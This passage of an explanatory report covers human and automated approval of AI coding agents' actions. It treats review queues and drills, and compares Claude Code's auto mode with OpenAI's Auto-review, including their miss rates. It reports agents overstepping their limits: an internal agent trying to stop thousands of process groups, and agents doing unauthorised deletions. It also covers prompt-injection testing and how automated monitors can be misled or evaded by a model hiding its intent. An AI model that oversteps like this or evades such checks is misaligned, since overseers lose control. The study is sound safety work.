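A manager who looked only at answered requests would choose the separate inboxes, even though they leave a third of the agents waiting for absent people. Counting each unanswered request as a wait longer than the test lasted avoids this mistake.

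To help show why reviewers miss hazards, the exercise should present eight of them before the burst, eight while more than 200 requests are waiting, and eight later, as the queue shrinks. Queue length should be measured when the reviewer opens the request, not when the agent sends it. If reviewers miss most hazards while the queue is longest and then improve, pressure is the likely cause. If they keep getting worse as the queue shrinks, tiredness is more likely.

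With only eight hazards at each stage, the difference between reviewers catching six before the burst and three during it could easily be chance. To reliably tell a catch rate of 75 per cent from one of 50 per cent, the company would need about 60 hazards at each stage, or seven or eight such mornings. Even then, the result would mostly describe those particular reviewers.

Reviewers may also work faster than the simulation predicted. If the last of the 300 got its answer after 40 minutes instead of 75, the company should check how many hazards the reviewers missed before treating the faster time as a success.

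The drill should measure the time to full stop, from the first alert until nothing is still running. The controller should count running programs and network connections directly. To make the drill realistic, some agents should have started sub-agents beforehand, and one machine should be cut off from the network.

Suppose the engineer orders the stop at 11:44, the screen shows success at 11:45 and the last sub-agent ends at 12:10. The time to full stop is 40 minutes, including 14 to make the decision and 26 to reach every agent. The company would learn that its biggest problem was the stop command, not the engineer's hesitation. If she had ordered the stop on the ambiguous alert alone, before clear evidence arrived at 11:40, the after-action report should commend her for it.

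Somebody outside the exercise has to keep watching the real systems. Staff also need an agreed phrase that means a problem is real and not part of the test.

### What a good result can't show

People who know that a test is coming are more alert than usual. The company could reduce this effect by announcing only that a test will take place some time in the next two months, but an unexpected shortage of reviewers and a flood of odd requests will still make some people suspicious. A drill on a Tuesday morning also gives little idea of how quickly anyone would respond at a weekend, when OpenAI's alerts came.

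The designers also choose the size of the burst. If they choose 300 requests because they think the team can handle 300, a good result mostly confirms what they believed. They would learn more by increasing the burst until the team fails. With four reviewers and a limit of 30 minutes, that should happen at about 120 requests. The company would then know the team's limit and could ask which real events might exceed it.

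The San Francisco blackout combined a surge of requests with power cuts at Waymo's own sites and a jammed emergency line, but designers tend to think of one fault at a time. A company that lists ten possible faults has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Testing the pairs alone would take nearly four years at one exercise a month.

By then the results would be out of date. If the company doubled its agents to 1,000 and kept six reviewers, the same faulty update would produce 600 requests instead of 300. Ordinary work would bring in 400 requests an hour, but the reviewers can answer only 360.

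## Ways to cut the load and the delay

When agents send more requests than reviewers can answer, a company can shorten the queue by granting more permission in advance, helping reviewers answer faster, changing the order in which they answer, bringing in more reviewers, or running fewer agents. It can also hand some of the reviewing to a program, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with their coding agents.

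The table applies a simple version of each of the five methods to the earlier burst. In that example, one reviewer answers 90 requests an hour, 60 usually arrive each hour, and an event at noon makes another 300 agents send a request.

| Change | Last of the 300 gets an answer after | Backlog clears after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 h 20 min | 10 h |
| Advance permission covers half of the ordinary requests | 3 h 20 min | 5 h |
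| Each review takes 20 seconds instead of 40 | 1 h 40 min | 2 h 30 min |
| The reviewer takes the urgent requests in the burst first | 3 h 20 min | 10 h |
| Two more reviewers start at 12:30 | 1 h 27 min | 1 h 51 min |
| The company runs half as many agents | 1 h 40 min | 2 h 30 min |

Changing the order improves neither figure, but if 20 of the 300 requests are urgent, the reviewer finishes those within 14 minutes.

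### Permission in advance

A company can let an agent work without approval inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, and require approval only for actions that reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 (93 per cent) stayed in the sandbox and needed no review by a human or an automated reviewer. The proportion depends on the work and on how the company sets up the sandbox.

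Rules can also permit particular commands. OpenAI recommends narrow rules, such as one that lets the agent run a project's tests, over a rule that allows any Python program. The broad rule removes far more approval requests, but a Python program can do almost anything its user can.

Some researchers have tried to fit permissions to the task. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), a model predicts which of 15 permissions a job needs. Under the recommended settings, it must be 80 per cent confident to grant a high-risk permission and 40 per cent confident to grant a low-risk one. The researchers decided beforehand that the system would be fit for companies only if it withheld a needed permission less than 10 per cent of the time and at least 90 per cent of the permissions it granted were correct. The first condition matters for the queue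 because the agent may have to ask a person for any permission it wrongly lacks.

A system can also stop requiring approval for a kind of command once people have approved it often enough. The program in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) does this, and would need 392 approvals in the case the paper describes. If people checked all 392 carefully and refused none, probably fewer than one such command in 130 is dangerous. But if they would recognise only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, they could approve all 392 even if one in 18 were dangerous.

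Approving whole plans also saves time, though an agent may not keep to its plan. If a plan covers 20 actions, reviewing it in five minutes saves more than eight minutes over reviewing each action for 40 seconds.

When one event causes many agents to send requests at once, advance permission helps only if it covers those requests. Waymo's regional blackout markings should do this for traffic signals that have gone dark. Plan approval can make a burst of requests worse. If an event upsets the plans of 300 agents and each new plan takes five minutes to review, the reviewers have 25 hours of work. Permissions that all expire at the same hour would also create a burst, so a company should stagger the expiry times.

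### Answering many requests together

When a faulty update makes 300 agents ask to run the same command, a reviewer can group the requests, spend ten minutes on the question once, and apply the answer to all of them. Unlike most of the other remedies, grouping is more useful when requests have a common cause, because they then tend to be alike.

The same command can have different effects in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. Each project's own files define what the command removes, so it can delete only files that the computer can rebuild in one project, but the source code and its history in another. A reviewer who approved 300 such requests as a group could destroy one team's work even if the other 299 requests were harmless.

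The Caper system saves a copy of the workspace and runs each command there first, sealed off from everything else. It records what the command changed and gives a short report to an AI model, which decides whether to keep the result or restore the copy. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, roughly 150 words, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record. A company could use reports like these to group requests by their effects.

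Reports on what an action would do could also save human reviewers time, though Wu, Chen and colleagues tested them only with AI models. The engineer in the database example spent three minutes finding out what a table contained. She might have learned this in seconds from a report on what the deletion would remove. But the report would slow down a reviewer who would otherwise have skipped that check, as fuller information did to people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

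A wrong answer does more harm when agents are grouped, because it reaches every agent in the group. A reviewer could release five agents first, check the results, and then release the rest.

### What to review first

In queueing theory, a simple rule is to rank requests by the cost per minute of waiting divided by the minutes the review will take, and to review the highest-ranked first. Suppose one agent is holding a database lock, which costs $100 a minute, and needs a four-minute review, while another is idle, which costs $1 a minute, and needs a 30-second review. Reviewing the agent with the lock first adds $4 in waiting costs for the idle agent, while the reverse order adds $50 for the agent with the lock.

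An action can be dangerous without being urgent. If an agent wants to delete a backup and can safely pause overnight, the request should wait for a reviewer who knows the system and isn't tired. Reversible actions can go to less experienced reviewers or an automated one.

A program can sort requests with little reviewer time, but it has to know what each agent is holding up. An agent that wrongly labels its own request as routine could put a dangerous action at the front of a fast queue. Triage also does little when all the requests in a burst are equally urgent. If 300 cars are blocking junctions, somebody still has to wait more than three hours.

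### Surge rosters and caps on agents

Extra reviewers help most if they start early. In the table, if two of them start half an hour after the burst, the last request is answered after 1 hour and 27 minutes. If they start two hours after it, the last answer takes 2 hours and 27 minutes. The company has to pay people to be available for events that may happen once a month, and give them enough practice to recognise a bad request. It also has to make sure that the same event doesn't affect them, since a failed login service that stops the agents could lock out the reviewers as well.

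A cap works before the event. If the longest acceptable wait is *T* hours, a company with *R* reviewers should run no more than

*N = R μ T / φ*

agents, where *μ* is the number of requests each reviewer can answer in an hour and *φ* the share of agents that one event could make ask at once. In the drill, six reviewers answered 60 requests an hour each, and the faulty update affected 60 per cent of the agents. If nobody should wait more than half an hour, the cap is 300 agents. The company had 500.

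The company can also stage its updates. If it sends each update to a tenth of its agents at a time, *φ* falls from 60 per cent to 6 per cent, and it could run 3,000 agents if update bursts were the only constraint. Ordinary work then limits the company to 630 agents, assuming 0.4 requests per agent per hour, as in the drill, and six reviewers who are busy 70 per cent of the time. Staged updates don't help when a service that every agent depends on fails, so a company should calculate its limit using the largest *φ* it can think of.

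A cap on the number of agents reduces the work that gets done. It is still the most dependable of the five remedies in a burst, because it limits how many requests can arrive and doesn't rely on anyone reacting well at the time.

### How Claude Code's auto mode checks an action

Auto mode, introduced in March 2026, replaces most human approvals in Claude Code with an automated reviewer. Anthropic has explained how the mode worked at launch.

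1. A separate program scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and files, for text that tries to take control of it. If it finds any, it warns the agent.
2. Actions that change nothing, such as searching files, run at once. So do commands that the user has permitted with a narrow rule. Auto mode sets aside very broad rules, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
3. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, on the reasoning that people can inspect and undo them later.
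4. Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, including most commands, web requests and attempts to start sub-agents. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision.
5. The automated reviewer first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If that answer is to block, it looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides.
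6. If it blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.
7. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If there is no screen on which to ask, it ends the run.

The rules cover four groups of actions: destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, using things the agent has no reason to trust, and skipping safeguards on shared systems. Anthropic's August announcement describes an agent inside the company that tried to stop processes on about two thousand groups of running programs, which would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands. It now has some rules, such as the one against sending secrets outside, that a user can't override without leaving auto mode.

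Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, and that administrators of large organisations would get an email before their default changed. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, in both the terminal and the VS Code editor.

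### OpenAI's Auto-review

In OpenAI's Auto-review, an automated reviewer checks only Codex's requests to go beyond its sandbox, not what Codex does inside it. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer assessed 720, approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way forward after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so people answered three requests instead of 720.

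Unlike auto mode as Anthropic described it, Auto-review can see the results of earlier actions and can look up missing information, although it rarely looks anything up. This gives it more information but also exposes it to misleading text in those results.

After repeated refusals, Claude Code starts prompting the user, whereas Codex's Auto-review interrupts the current turn and leaves the agent stopped. Auto-review does this after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can let the agent retry one refused action, but the automated reviewer still checks it and may refuse again.

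Trębacz and colleagues don't present Auto-review as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it, and a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless or do the harm inside the sandbox.

### How often automated reviewers are wrong

The published error rates range from a few per cent to more than 80, mainly because the tests used very different actions.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
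|---|---|---|
| Auto mode on real actions at Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode on artificial attacks, before and after changes | 12%, then 7% | not given |
| Auto mode on ambiguous instructions (AmPermBench) | 81% | 20% |
| Auto-review on artificial cases of agents exceeding instructions | 10% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved, from real use |

The 17 per cent comes from 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic could have lowered the rate by using only the quick first answer, which missed 6.6 per cent of these actions but blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones, or 850 in every 10,000. Adding the second look cut those interruptions to 40 but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17 per cent.

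In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a person who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and showed Anthropic some that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the automated reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the reviewer improved, but Anthropic warns against treating 7 per cent as the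 miss rate in ordinary use.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test the two products against instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The difference reflects the models more than the automated reviewers, because with no approval checks the rates were 0.09 per cent for Claude and 19.03 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI has since changed Auto-review.

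Wu, Chen and colleagues independently tested auto mode on 682 tasks in which the obvious way to do the job causes harm. The agent caused harm in 19.7 per cent of them with no approval, 14.8 per cent with auto mode, and 10 per cent when Caper took over the checking inside Claude Code. On other tasks, where the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the agent caused harm in 62.7 per cent with auto mode and 6.9 per cent with Caper.

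The automated reviewer in these tests ran on an OpenAI model instead of one of Anthropic's, so the percentages don't describe the product people use. They do suggest a weakness in judging a command by its text. Stricter judgement wouldn't fix this, because an AI model given only the text and conversation blocked 62 per cent of harmless commands, compared with 1 per cent when it was given their effects. Caper's decisions took a median of 3.2 seconds. It can't undo anything that leaves the sealed workspace, such as an email, so it has to cut off the network while it tests a command.

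### The AmPermBench study

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 instructions that had a clear purpose but unclear limits, such as a request to remove old branches of a project without saying which ones. The instructions covered the routine tasks of removing branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81 per cent of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

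BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, reports that 115 of 142 unsafe actions went ahead. Combining these counts with the rates in the paper shows that 51 of the 115 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check. The automated reviewer checked and allowed the other 64. Checking file edits would therefore close a large gap, but the reviewer missed 70 per cent of the unsafe actions it did check. It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked, so it wasn't simply too lenient.

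The study's only version dates from 4 April 2026, ten days after Anthropic described auto mode, and BestHub says the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results therefore predate the changes Anthropic announced in August. Some of those changes, such as checking for unsaved work before a command discards it, relate to the same kinds of job as those in the study. Anthropic didn't mention the study in its August announcement, and Wu, Chen and colleagues still described project edits as exempt in October.

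Ji and colleagues point out that the tests behind the 81 per cent figure and Anthropic's 17 per cent used different work, so the results don't contradict each other. Ambiguous instructions are also hard for people to judge, and an AI model did much of the grading, with people checking it. The result matters most to companies whose staff give agents short, vague instructions about shared systems.

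### One flaw in every agent

Unlike human reviewers, who make different mistakes, copies of one automated reviewer tend to make the same one. The main part of auto mode's instructions is "the same for everyone", although companies can add their own rules.

Suppose a common cause makes 1,000 agents attempt the same dangerous command. If 1,000 people each review one copy and have a 13.6 per cent chance of refusing it, about 864 copies will run. An automated reviewer that misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands, as auto mode did in the same study, might at the extreme treat all 1,000 copies alike, with an 89 per cent chance that none run and an 11 per cent chance that all do. On average 110 would run, so the automated reviewer is a much better choice, and even its worst case of 1,000 isn't far above the 864 that people would let through.

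With human reviewers, 136 people refuse the command and some of them probably tell somebody, but when the automated reviewer makes its shared mistake, nobody refuses and the company gets no such warning. A company can reduce this risk by sending a sample of approved actions to a different model or to a person, and by trying each new version of the automated reviewer on a few agents first.

### When many sessions return to people at once

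Wrongly blocked actions should seldom send an agent back to its user. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach the twenty blocks that send the agent back. Three blocks in a row also send it back, but that would be extremely rare by chance.

A common cause, such as the failure of a shared login service, could quickly lead many agents to turn to their users at once. The agents might start searching for other credentials, which auto mode is designed to block, and after three blocks in a row each would turn to its user. This is an inference from the published rules, not a reported event.

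The result would differ from the San Francisco blackout because each prompt goes to the person who started that session, not to a shared pool. Someone with three sessions would get three prompts, which is manageable during working hours. Overnight sessions, such as the research agents that the robotics company Nuro runs in auto mode, would wait for someone to answer. Claude Code sub-agents working in the background wouldn't add any prompts. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the code of eleven coding agents, found that Claude Code turns these sub-agents' requests into refusals and that each sub-agent keeps its own count.

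The actions that reach people this way are also unusually likely to be dangerous, since an automated reviewer has just blocked several. People might look harder at a rare prompt than at the fiftieth of the day. Anthropic's test doesn't show whether they do, because it planted the dangerous command among routine prompts. A company that doubts its staff would notice a dangerous action could have the agent stop, as Codex does, and restart it only after someone has checked why it stopped.

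### Which decisions to leave to people

The case for automated review is strongest at a large laboratory, where people can't check every action. Anthropic's 30,000 agents each make about 45 decisions an hour. If only three in 10,000 of those decisions reached a person, as in OpenAI's snapshot, there would be about 400 requests an hour, which five people could answer on an ordinary day. Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying that, for the main risks, automated review is far safer than "the average human reviewer". The studies of tired reviewers support her. But the average reviewer is a low standard, and Anthropic tells users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

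Better tools matter most for those decisions. Mitchell and colleagues object that explanations take up reviewers' limited attention. They are right when a reviewer gets hundreds of prompts a day, but one who gets ten has time to read an explanation of what each command would do. Automated review of routine actions could bring the number down that far, provided that the company doesn't use the time saved to start more agents.

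A cap therefore still matters when a program does most of the reviewing. Romanchuk and Bondar propose limiting how many decisions agents generate. That would be impractical for every decision at a laboratory, but it can work for the few that need a person. Laboratories should plan for the number of those decisions that one bad event could produce at once.

Code changes are a hard case because people can reverse them easily only until the code does damage. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced a service that reviews proposed changes, fixes them, and approves those that a team's policy allows. *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the service may miss bugs and security flaws. Auto mode lets agents edit project files unchecked on the grounds that people can review the edits later. If a team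 also lets Claude Ship approve the finished change, that review may never happen.
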